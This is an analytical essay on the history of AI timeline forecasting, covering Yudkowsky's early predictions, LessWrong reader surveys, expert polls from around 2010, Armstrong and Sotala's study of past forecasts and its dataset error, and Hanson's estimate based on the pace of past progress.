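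He still compared AI with nanotechnology. He argued that AI differed from other dangerous technologies because programmers could give it a conscience, and a friendly AI could then help with the other dangers. He also warned against rejecting a technology merely because it might end humanity. People who found all such risks equally unacceptable might reject a plan with a 20% risk of extinction in favor of one with a 5% chance of avoiding danger altogether and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. The second plan's overall risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%.

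MIRI dates its change of focus to around 2003, two years after this book-length treatment of the problem. The documents suggest that the change came in two stages. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that Friendliness was essential and that his theory went a long way towards achieving it. He called the fear of minds in general unfounded because he believed power corrupts only humans, and he saw no good reason for a friendly AI not to become superintelligent as fast as it could. He later came to think that Friendliness was an unsolved problem and had to be solved before anything was built. On his website, Yudkowsky describes a 2004 paper as an attempt to say what people might want from a Friendly AI "if we had the technical knowledge to build one". He also considers everything he wrote up to 2002 "completely obsolete".

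The institute still intended to build an AI. On its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, it gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 it still aimed to develop a safe AI, but it had added the aim of supporting a research community.

Did the expected dates change too? In a mailing-list message of January 2002, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: When Singularity?*, gave his current estimate to a correspondent who had found an older one in the archives. The institute's website text of 2004 survives in a blog post by Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*. With the dates already mentioned, these give the following sequence:

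| When written | Estimate | What was supposed to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | 2020 | AI, at the current rate of progress |
| January 2001 (according to the correspondent) | 2008 to 2025 | The Singularity |
| 2001 | 2005 to 2020, probably about 2008 or 2010 | The institute's own superhuman AI |
| January 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | The Singularity |
| By April 2004 | "next few years or decades" | Smarter-than-human intelligence |

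The entries do not all refer to the same event, so small differences mean little. But Yudkowsky's dates were no later in January 2002 than before he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*. He began to put safety first while he still expected superhuman AI within about ten years, so a longer timeline cannot explain the start of the change. His view of whether intelligence brings good values did change. The early date made the new problem urgent, as it had the old project. The evidence for 2003 to 2005 is weaker because the website's wording is too vague to show whether his own estimate had moved.

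### What the forecasts say about Yudkowsky's judgement

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, used these forecasts to argue that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky. By then Yudkowsky was writing that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that many people were adopting this estimate because they trusted Yudkowsky's judgment. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* begins with two predictions that Garfinkel considered clear failures: that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default, and that Yudkowsky's small team had a substantial chance of building AGI by around the same year. Garfinkel thought they showed Yudkowsky's tendency to hold dramatic views with too much confidence.

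Garfinkel said he had deliberately selected poor predictions, so they can show that Yudkowsky made serious mistakes, but not how often he made them or whether other forecasters did better. Garfinkel noted that Hanson had praised the CYC project, which now looks like a dead end.

One critic of the post compared it to digging up old high-school essays, since Yudkowsky was 20 when he published *The Plan to Singularity*. Garfinkel had expected this objection and answered that 20 is not that young, that Yudkowsky had already thought hard about the subject, and that his fear of nanotechnology closely resembled his later fear of AI. Yudkowsky's youth is a fair reason to give the early forecasts less weight, but it is a weaker excuse for the recruiting page, which Garfinkel dates to 2005 at the latest. Yudkowsky was by then in his mid-twenties and still expected a tiny team to build AGI from his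 own theory.

Garfinkel also pointed out that Yudkowsky has disowned his early work, asking readers of his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This counts in his favour, because someone who has recognized a mistake is less likely to repeat it, but the predictions remain part of his record. The most important question is whether he learned anything about forecasting, and on this Garfinkel had found only essays about why Yudkowsky took so long to see the danger of AI.

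In an imaginary dialogue published in 2021, Yudkowsky quoted his 1999 estimates of a seed AI in 2020 and nanotechnological war before 2015, and explained that almost nobody at the time put probability distributions on forecasts. Yet *The Plan to Singularity*, published on 1 January 2000, includes such a distribution for nanotechnology. Its entire 95% range has passed without the technology arriving, so the replies do least to rebut this example of overconfidence.

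The AI forecast is a less clear case. Garfinkel left out the institute's sentence saying that its date was "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding. The stronger criticism is that Yudkowsky overrated his own designs. Garfinkel had not studied the technical papers closely, but he knew of no promising later work that built on "Coding a Transhuman AI". Yudkowsky no longer considers his main 2002 theoretical paper, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", useful for building AI.

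Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed in the comments that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he called a mixed record the "price of entry" for opening up a new field. He thought the main reason to listen to such a person was to learn which ideas to take seriously, not to copy their probabilities. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that people making decisions also need good probabilities. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction by a pandemic matters in only one case out of 10,000, but if the chance is below 50%, that work keeps more than half its value.

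The institute's beginnings support Shah. Yudkowsky saw very early that superhuman AI deserved attention, but his plan depended on when he expected AI and nanotechnology to arrive. He expected nanotechnology in 2010 and AI in 2020, so he decided that AI had to come faster. If he had expected AI ten years before nanotechnology, the race between them would have given him no reason to hurry.

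## What dates did LessWrong members and AI experts give around 2010, and how reliable were they?

Yudkowsky had wanted a superhuman AI by 2010, but by then the readers his essays had attracted expected to wait much longer. The median LessWrong member put the Singularity in 2067 when asked in 2009, and in 2080 when asked in 2011. Polls of experts produced earlier dates for human-level AI, mostly between 2035 and 2050, but the results depended heavily on who replied. People from the LessWrong community also studied past AI forecasts and found little reason to trust such predictions.

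### What LessWrong members expected

Scott Alexander, who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, surveyed its readers and asked, among other things, what year they expected the Singularity. The median answer in 2009 was mid-2067. In 2011, 1,090 people took the survey, more than six times as many as in 2009, and the median was 2080. A quarter of the answers were 2050 or earlier, and a quarter were 2150 or later. The means are useless because a few people gave years such as 100,000.

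Each person gave only one year, so the quartiles measure how much members disagreed, not how uncertain any one of them was. Someone who answered 2080 may still have thought a Singularity before 2030 was quite possible.

Until 2012, members could read the question as asking for either an overall median or a conditional one, which assumes that the Singularity happens eventually. Someone who gives the Singularity a 60% chance of ever happening, spread evenly from 2020 to 2120, has a conditional median of 2070, halfway through the period. Their overall median is 2103, because the total probability grows by 0.6 percentage points a year and takes about 83 years to reach 50%. With a 45% chance, the conditional median would still be 2070, but there would be no overall median, because the total probability would never reach 50%.

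In the 2011 survey, Alexander told people he would take a blank answer to mean "never", and one reader later said they had given a date only for that reason. Blank answers were left out of the median, which moved it closer to a conditional one. In the 2012 survey, which 1,195 people took, Alexander asked explicitly for the conditional median.

The change from 2067 to 2080 is weak evidence that members had become more pessimistic. People with the same beliefs could give dates 33 years apart depending on how they read the question, so a change in how many read it each way could produce a 13-year shift. On the other hand, most of the survey's other results were within a percentage point or two of those from 2009, which suggests that the newcomers thought much like the earlier members. To check whether an earlier question that mentioned the year 2100 had influenced the dates, Alexander changed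 the question order after 104 responses. He found no significant difference.

### What the experts said

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) collects a dozen polls on human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports the most ambitious poll of the period, for which they questioned four groups in late 2012 and 2013. The dates below are medians, so half of each group gave an earlier year and half a later one.

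| Poll | Answers | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein's online poll, 2007 | 888 | unknown | not asked | 2030 to 2050 (one date each) | not asked |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | unknown | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 | 41% | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | 37 | unknown | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
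| Müller and Bostrom: conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Müller and Bostrom: two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek Association for AI | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Müller and Bostrom: 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom: all four groups | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

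The polls' results agree less than they seem to, because the polls were about different achievements. The AGI-09 dates are for passing a Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a human in conversation. The same 21 people gave 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist who published most of his interviews on LessWrong, asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. By HLMI, Müller and Bostrom meant AI that can do most jobs, which might arrive later than the AI Kruel asked about.

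The AGI-09 pollsters also asked participants to imagine an extra $100 billion of funding, though a typo turned this into $1 billion on some forms. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, participants moved their dates by only a few years in response. These researchers evidently didn't think a shortage of money was the main obstacle to AGI, whereas Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 had assumed that money and effort could save ten years or more.

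*When will we get our robot overlords?* (Sandberg 2011) briefly summarizes the views of participants at the Winter Intelligence conference, which FHI held in January 2011. They thought human-level AI would probably come by mid-century but could take much longer, with a 50% date of 2050 and a 90% date of 2150. They considered industry, universities, and the military or government the most likely to develop machine intelligence first.

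Müller and Bostrom's results have the same long tail. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040, but people could choose any year up to 5000, and some very late answers pulled the mean to 2081. People could also tick "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the medians. Only 7 of the 170 people ticked it for the 50% date, so including them would make little difference. For the 90% date, 28 people did. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the 90% median from the 50th to about the 60th percentile of the other 142 answers, so the published median of 2075 is probably somewhat too early.

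LessWrong members therefore gave later dates than almost every group of experts, which is surprising for a community with a reputation for expecting superintelligence soon. Much of the difference probably arises because LessWrong members were dating the Singularity and the experts were dating HLMI. Müller and Bostrom asked separately how long superintelligence would take after HLMI, and the median answer from the most-cited AI authors was a 50% chance within 30 years. Adding those 30 years to their HLMI date of 2050 gives about 2080, the same year as the median in LessWrong's 2011 survey. Adding medians is crude, but it suggests that the two groups did not differ greatly about the date.

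### How the choice of respondents changed the answers

Kruel's interviews offer the clearest comparison, because he asked everyone much the same questions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* separates the people who worked specifically on AGI from other AI researchers. The median date was 2031 for the first group and 2062 for the second. This 31-year gap is larger than the gap between any two 50% dates in the table.

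AI Impacts suggests two reasons why AGI researchers would be too optimistic. People who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers had also thought most about the problem, so we can't assume that the later dates were better.

In Müller and Bostrom's poll the difference was smaller: 2040 for people at the AGI conferences and 2050 for the most-cited authors. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, or 42%, which helps explain why the overall median was 2040 even though the other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom also asked which approaches might contribute most to creating AI. In the AGI group, 46% chose whole brain emulation, another name for uploading, but none of the most-cited authors did.

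They disagreed even more about what would follow. The median AGI participant gave superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors. On average, the AGI participants gave an existential catastrophe a 24% chance, and the most-cited authors gave it 8%.

Another worry is that people who consider the subject silly don't reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told the pollsters, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To try to measure this effect, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 non-respondents from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email. Three answered, and the two from the group of most-cited authors expected HLMI earlier than the rest of that group. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected later dates, but they admitted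 that the sample was very small. Someone with Dreyfus's opinion would probably have ignored the second request too.

In his 2016 review of timelines for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser objected to most of these polls because the participants were mostly not AI scientists, were mainly researchers and enthusiasts of human-level AI, or had not been chosen by an objective standard. He thought only the poll of the most-cited authors avoided all three problems. The best evidence of what AI experts believed around 2010 therefore comes from 29 people, who were older and more senior than the average academic. AI Impacts' table of polls lists this group with the dates 2022, 2040 and 2075, but these are the medians for all 170 answers. Anyone relying on that table would have thought the leading researchers expected HLMI ten years earlier than they did.

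The other polls had much weaker samples. Bruce Klein, then at the Singularity Institute and the AI company Novamente, collected his 888 answers from people whom AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes as "friends" of an unspecified kind. Müller and Bostrom noted a significant overlap between the people at AGI-09 and those at the Winter Intelligence conference. Bostrom helped run the polls behind six of the table's nine rows, and some participants had come to conferences that he or Müller had organized. These polls agree partly because the same people were answering similar questions from the same pollsters.

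People further from this circle gave later dates. In 2005, 26 contributors to reports on emerging technologies, few of whom worked in AI, gave a median date of 2085 for machines equivalent to the human brain. In 2006, pollsters asked the audience at a conference marking fifty years of AI when machines could first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% said in more than 50 years and 41% said never. The demanding wording probably explains some of this, since a machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect of a human mind.

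An informal poll by Hanson suggested a much longer wait. He asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the past twenty years, and about half said 5 to 10%. At a constant 10% every twenty years, getting from the start to human level would take 200 years, and at 5% it would take 400. Of the six people who commented on acceleration, only one thought progress was speeding up. Hanson's question had the advantage that experts know the past better than the future, but his method assumed that progress would continue at the same pace and that researchers could measure their distance from a goal nobody had reached. When pollsters put similar questions to a much larger group in 2016, the answers did not seem to imply such long waits.

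The oldest poll in the collection dates from 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected a machine with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50 years. AI Impacts puts the median at about 50 years, longer than the median wait in most of the polls around 2010. These results contradict the common belief that early AI researchers always expected success within a few years, though a few prominent people did famously promise it.

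### Do forecasters expect AI within their own lifetimes?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute tested how good such forecasts were. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the institute. The earliest predictions were from the 1950s, and 95 of the 257 gave a date for human-level AI.

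Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a year with 50% probability, Armstrong used that year, and if they gave a range, he used the midpoint. If they gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. He also had to decide whether "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date, which can change the result by fifteen years.

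Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts. Psychologists have found that experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly at unique tasks without it. Human-level AI would arrive only once, and most forecasters would get no feedback on their predictions during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that needs only money and hard work, which project managers can estimate fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture still unproved at the time. Forecasts based on computing power, like those of the 1990s, treat AI as a matter of hard work. Armstrong and Sotala complained that the forecasters often failed to show that no new ideas were needed.

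They then tested two popular suspicions about AI forecasters. The first was the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict exciting technology will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time for them to benefit from it. Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired*, proposed the law in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Pattie Maes, an MIT researcher who had looked at public predictions that we would upload our minds to computers. According to the story that reached Kelly, each forecaster expected this to happen around the time they turned seventy, but nobody had kept the data.

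When Armstrong presented the database on LessWrong in *AI timeline predictions*, he thought it did not include the forecasters' ages. Sotala found them in a separate file. He assumed everyone would live to 80 and found that 31 of 65 forecasts put AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 put it afterwards.

This already suggests that forecasters had no strong tendency to predict AI in time for them to see it, but the law is about dates close to the forecaster's death. In the paper, Armstrong and Sotala compared the dates in 55 forecasts with the year each forecaster could expect to die. Only 12 (22%) were within five years of it. Armstrong and Sotala did not calculate how many to expect by chance. As a rough comparison, if the dates were spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, the eleven years centered on it would contain 18% of them.

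AI Impacts later tested the law with a cleaned version of the data. If people predict that AGI will arrive near the end of their lives, older forecasters should predict shorter waits, so age and predicted wait should have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

AI Impacts suggested that the law might still apply to uploading and the Singularity, since these could save people from death more directly than human-level AI could. The 2011 LessWrong survey is some evidence against this. The median age was 25, and an American of that age could expect to live another 52 years, until about 2063. The median date for the Singularity was 2080. Members might have hoped to live much longer, since on average they gave a 24% chance that someone then living would reach the age of 1,000. But if they were choosing dates to reassure themselves, they would probably have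 chosen one within a normal lifespan.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

The second suspicion was that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away. A forecaster who does this can claim that their work will soon matter, with little risk of being proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 of the 95 forecasts to experts, and 21 of these put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. In total, 34 forecasts, or 36%, fell within a window of only ten years.

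Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. It is weak partly because some people may honestly have thought that AI was twenty years away. The suspicion is more serious if each generation predicts the same wait. AI Impacts found that forecasts from before and after 2000 had similar waits, but this is not very surprising, because most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another. The six forecasts from before 1980 were more optimistic, with waits that were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of this happening by chance is one half to the sixth power, or about 1.6%.

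Armstrong and Sotala used the wrong data when they concluded that expertise added nothing to these forecasts. They had found almost the same pattern of waiting times among experts and non-experts, but Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, found that their spreadsheet had no column recording whether a forecaster was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she worked out that they had instead used a column called "expert authority", which apparently marked forecasts that relied on expert intuition without giving further reasons.

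The non-experts therefore included AI researchers who had given arguments, such as Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter. The experts included Brad Darrach, a journalist who had written about AI for *Life* magazine and repeated researchers' opinions. Five people, including Moravec, Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were in both groups because the database included several of their forecasts.

AI Impacts had meanwhile sorted the forecasters by what they did. It had also removed duplicates, summaries of polls and repeated forecasts that one person had made within ten years, and it had added a few that were missing. This left 65 forecasts. After Grace found the error, Armstrong used the new groups to calculate how far ahead people had placed AI:

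| Group | Median date, forecasts since 2000 | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although the medians come from only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others. AGI researchers resemble futurists more than other AI researchers. Armstrong still saw a preference for forecasts of 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". But that range, which holds 36% of forecasts overall, now spans fifteen years instead of ten, so the preference seems weaker than in 2012, even allowing for AI Impacts' different way of dating the forecasts.

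Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data. He argued that expert forecasts still deserved distrust because experts disagreed widely, many of their past forecasts had failed, and people rarely learn to do this kind of task well. In October 2017 MIRI added a warning to the 2012 paper that a dataset error had affected its findings.

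His argument from disagreement is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on how anyone sorted the forecasters. Gaps of fifty years were common in the database, and if two people give dates fifty years apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 25 years or more. Some forecasts had also already failed, since the seven AI researchers in the cleaned data who made forecasts before 2000 had a median date of 1988. But the correction removes the evidence that AI researchers were merely repeating what everyone else thought. Their dates differed from those of other groups, though nobody could test whether they were also more accurate before AGI arrived.

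Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 forecasts that had already failed gave waiting times for AI much like those of all the others, and inferred that the newer forecasts might have the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. A forecast made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted AI in less than 22 years. Forecasts that have already failed therefore tend to be the short ones, and they should look shorter than a collection that includes forecasts whose dates haven't arrived. If they look the same, the older forecasts probably followed a different pattern from the newer ones. That would be mildly good news for the newer forecasts, though 15 cases are too few to establish much either way.

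### How narrow was the collection?

The makeup of the collection is another reason for caution. In 2016, Muehlhauser identified three groups that made about 70% of its 65 forecasts: the earliest AI scientists, who made five, all before 1971; the futurists of the 1990s; and the people Kruel interviewed. He gave the number of remaining forecasts as 29, but it was probably 19. The three groups made 5 + 18 + 23 = 46 forecasts, which is 71% of 65, and another 29 would bring the total to 75.

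Muehlhauser suspected that people from the machine-learning community would have found a fairly different set of forecasts from the one MIRI's contractors collected. He had come across several forecasts that were missing from the collection, and he expected that he would find many more if he read further.

Public forecasts also overrepresent people with something exciting to announce. AI Impacts compared polls with public statements by similar kinds of people and found that about half of the polls gave later dates, while the rest gave roughly the same dates. It put the difference at around a decade. The comparison is rough, partly because Kruel's interviews count as one of the polls and also supply 23 of the 65 public forecasts.

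## Why did so many put AGI decades away, and why did some disagree?

The polls around 2010 recorded dates but few reasons. People who expected AGI in mid-century or later pointed out that neural networks performed poorly, that nobody knew how to write the software for a mind, and that earlier AI researchers had promised far too much. Some thought that copying a human brain was a more dependable route than designing a mind from scratch. Anyone who expected AGI within twenty years also risked sounding like a crank. Most of these are better reasons to be uncertain about the date than to expect a late one. Shane Legg had much the same evidence but expected human-level AGI in about 2025.

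### Weak results and missing ideas

LessWrong members have since recalled that in about 2008 even neural network enthusiasts had little to show beyond programs that read handwritten digits. Hindsight can distort such memories, but AI in general still looked weak in August 2012, when Hanson attended a conference on uncertainty in AI. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that described short videos in sentences. According to Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate*, human judges found only 26.7% of its sentences true and thought that 7.9% described something important in the video. Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, called this "actually pretty impressive" given how hard the problem was.

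Poor results from small networks are a weak guide to what large ones can do. Bostrom had made a similar point about the AI programs of the 1970s, which ran on computers he compared to insects' nervous systems. By the end of 2009, the hardware for neural networks also seemed about to improve. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg mentioned a paper in which graphics cards trained large deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, about a hundred times faster than ordinary processors. But researchers had been trying neural networks on ever faster machines for decades, so a skeptic could reasonably ask why the next hundredfold increase would make the difference. The human brain proves that some network of neurons can be generally intelligent, but we can't infer from it when anyone will build one.

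Others thought AI mainly lacked ideas. In January 2010, the futurist David Wood wrote in *AI, buggy software, and the Singularity* that nobody could use Moore's law to date AGI without also estimating progress in software. He knew of no such estimate and guessed that the next AGI conference would be the best place to find one. Four years later, the notes for *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, still listed software as "a substantial bottleneck". Armstrong and Sotala cite a stronger claim by the physicist David Deutsch, that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

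How far away this argument puts AGI depends on how many insights are missing. Suppose AGI needs five and researchers find one every ten years on average, at random intervals. The expected wait is 50 years, and the chance of finding all five within 20 years is about 5%. But nobody in 2010 knew the number. If it is equally likely to be anything from one to nine, the average is still five, but the chance of AGI within 20 years rises to about 22%. People who said AGI needed several unknown insights therefore had good reason to be unsure of the date, but they couldn't rule out an early one without knowing that the number was large.

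### Copying a brain instead of designing a mind

Whole brain emulation seemed to avoid the need for insight into how thinking works. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for it. Researchers would scan a preserved brain finely enough to record its neurons and their connections, software would rebuild the network from the images, and a computer would run it. If every part behaved like the original, the copy would think, even if nobody understood how. Armstrong and Sotala classed this as a "plan", their term for a prediction that a particular project will succeed if somebody decides to do it.

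People could also measure progress towards emulation, at least in microscopes and computers. Simulating a whole brain at the level of detail the Blue Brain researchers wanted would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. To reach that speed, supercomputers had to double in speed about 16 times from the fastest one of 2005. They would get there in 2023 if speed doubled every 13 months, or in 2030 if it doubled every 18. On either trend the hardware would be ready well before 2050, so the date of the first emulation depended on progress in scanning brains and modeling their neurons.

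Those steps were less predictable. A scan of dead tissue shows which neurons connect, but a working copy also requires knowing how each neuron responds to its inputs. Legg expected neuroscientists to have much more detailed wiring information soon, but he wrote that this information was "not all that enlightening" by itself, and that neuroscientists had only a limited ability to watch the cortex in action. Critics of emulation added that one can copy a program without copying the physics of the chip because engineers design computers in layers. There was no reason for evolution to have organized the brain this way, so a faithful copy might have to include a great deal of chemistry.

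A second route to human-level machines can't be a reason to expect them later. If someone gives ordinary AI and brain emulation each an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2060, the chance that at least one arrives by then is 75%. The possibility of emulation could make people more confident that machines would match humans this century, and it may explain why some who thought ordinary AI was centuries away still took the subject seriously.

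Hanson was one of them. He thought ordinary AI might take three more centuries, during which an economy that doubles every 15 years would double 20 times. If emulations arrived halfway through and the economy then doubled every month, the last ten doublings would take ten months instead of 150 years. His estimate of centuries therefore holds only if emulation doesn't come first.

### What could earlier failures teach?

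AI researchers had a history of broken promises. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The British government cut funding for AI after a critical report in 1973, and American funders became more demanding at about the same time. Funding fell sharply again in the late 1980s. People who remembered these slumps had good reason to distrust new promises of AGI within twenty years.

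This history is much less informative about how much longer AGI would take. By 2010, every forecast of AGI before 2010 had failed, but that would have been equally true whether AGI was due in 2011 or 2211. The length of the search is slightly more informative. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of the chance of success after nothing but failures. If we count each of the 54 years from 1956 to 2009 as one failed attempt, the rule gives a probability of 55/(55 + n) that the next n years will fail too. This falls to one half when n is 55, so the median date is about 2065. The chance of success within 20 years is 20/75, or about 27%.

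The rule is crude because it ignores growth in computing power and in the field. But it suggests that a cautious person in 2010 could reasonably have put their median estimate in the 2060s, as long as they also took the possibility of AGI by 2030 seriously.

The early failures were also less widespread than people remembered. Most of the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll had expected a long wait, and Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI in 2013, thought the group had done "pretty well". People who discounted all expert forecasts because of Simon's were treating the most quotable forecasters as typical of their profession.

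The broken promises had given the subject a bad reputation. In the comments on his 2009 post, Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet and left AGI out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". In a 2022 interview, excerpted in *DeepMind*, he recalled that 10 to 12 years earlier people in the field had considered AGI "lunatic fringe". Several had rolled their eyes and walked away from him, and some of them later applied for jobs at his company. He also had trouble hiring for AGI safety. His first recruit, in about 2013, had already published on the subject but agreed to work on it only part-time because he feared damaging his career.

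Embarrassment is a reason to keep quiet about an early date, whether or not the date is right. If it had hidden many early forecasts, we would expect public statements to give later dates than polls, where answering is less risky. AI Impacts found roughly the opposite, with public forecasts often about a decade earlier. The stigma probably did more to discourage people from examining the case for early AGI than to change the dates of those who had examined it.

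### Hanson's two centuries

Hanson began his informal poll with his own area, probability. He guessed that in twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration, and a few others at the 2012 conference who had worked in it that long roughly agreed. At a constant pace, the remaining distance would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries.

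This is an "outside view", a forecast based on the record of similar cases instead of a model of the case itself. Looking at past projects helps correct people's usual optimism about their own. Hanson also asked researchers to judge their field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because they might otherwise have redrawn its boundaries around whatever had gone well. However, this precaution left out any new field that had emerged since then.

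He kept adding answers until 2017, and they varied widely. Claire Cardie said that natural language processing had come 20% of the way, which leaves 80 years. Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training, which leaves more than 1,980 years. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that fit a set of rules, had passed human level twenty years before. An average of such answers depends heavily on which fields are included, and AGI may not require every field to finish.

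The calculation also assumes a constant pace. If the pace instead multiplies smoothly by g every 20 years, and the last 20 years covered a fraction p of the distance, the remaining wait is 20 × log_g(1 + (g − 1)/p) − 20 years. From 2012 this gives:

| Change in pace every 20 years | Remaining wait if 10% is done | Remaining wait if 5% is done |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 years (2192) | 380 years (2392) |
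| Doubles | 49 years (2061) | 68 years (2080) |
| Quadruples | 30 years (2042) | 39 years (2051) |

Even a pace that doubles only once every 20 years brings the dates into this century. If a field covered 10% of the distance while its pace was doubling, it covered about 4.1% in the first decade and 5.9% in the second. Hanson's researchers could not have measured the distance to human-level ability that precisely, so "no noticeable acceleration" is compatible with arrival in either 2061 or 2192. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, raised the possibility that researchers think of steady exponential growth as normal progress and don't call it acceleration. She also wondered whether Hanson, who collected the answers in conversation, had encouraged people to be modest or agree with him.

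After a few years, some people on Hanson's own list began to report acceleration. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, with later updates) records no such reports in 2012 or 2013 but four between 2014 and 2016, in robotics, data analysis and language. Three of those four people said the acceleration had come in the last few years, when deep learning was spreading. Two others surveyed between 2014 and 2016 reported a slowdown.

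Critics later objected that the inputs to AI research had not been constant. Suppose that researchers' computing power grew a thousandfold during the 20 years in which they covered 10% of the distance. Keeping up that pace would require another thousandfold increase for each remaining 10%, or a 10²⁷-fold increase in total. The fastest computers of 2012 performed about 10¹⁶ operations per second, so the final machine would perform 10⁴³. On Bostrom's high estimate for the brain, that equals 10²⁶ human brains. It is hard to believe that AGI needs so much computing power when a single brain is enough for general intelligence.

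Hanson could reply that researchers had seen steady progress while their computers improved exponentially. This would fit Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", the suggestion that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware. Hanson could add that having enough hardware doesn't mean having the right program. The objection therefore doesn't settle when AGI will arrive, but it makes a constant pace over two centuries look implausible.

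Much of the disagreement was about whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones. Hanson was inclined to believe that intelligence consists of a huge number of separate tricks, which would make the average pace of past progress a good guide. Yudkowsky thought intelligence depends mostly on a few general principles, so one discovery could advance many fields at once. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still thought AI was at least a century away and unlikely to be "lumpy" enough to arrive without much warning.

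A larger poll in 2016 produced a very different result from the same kind of question. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) applies the constant-pace calculation to 107 machine-learning researchers and gets a median of 36 years from 2020, or 2056. The same calculation gives 372 years for Hanson's list. Experience accounts for part of the gap:

| Group | People | Median wait from 2020 |
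|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

The veterans may have judged progress more strictly, or the newcomers may have seen only the years when it was fast. Either way, the constant-pace method gives different answers depending on which years people remember. When the 2016 pollsters asked researchers directly when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI, the median was also 2056, so asking about past progress evidently doesn't always produce later dates than asking for a forecast.

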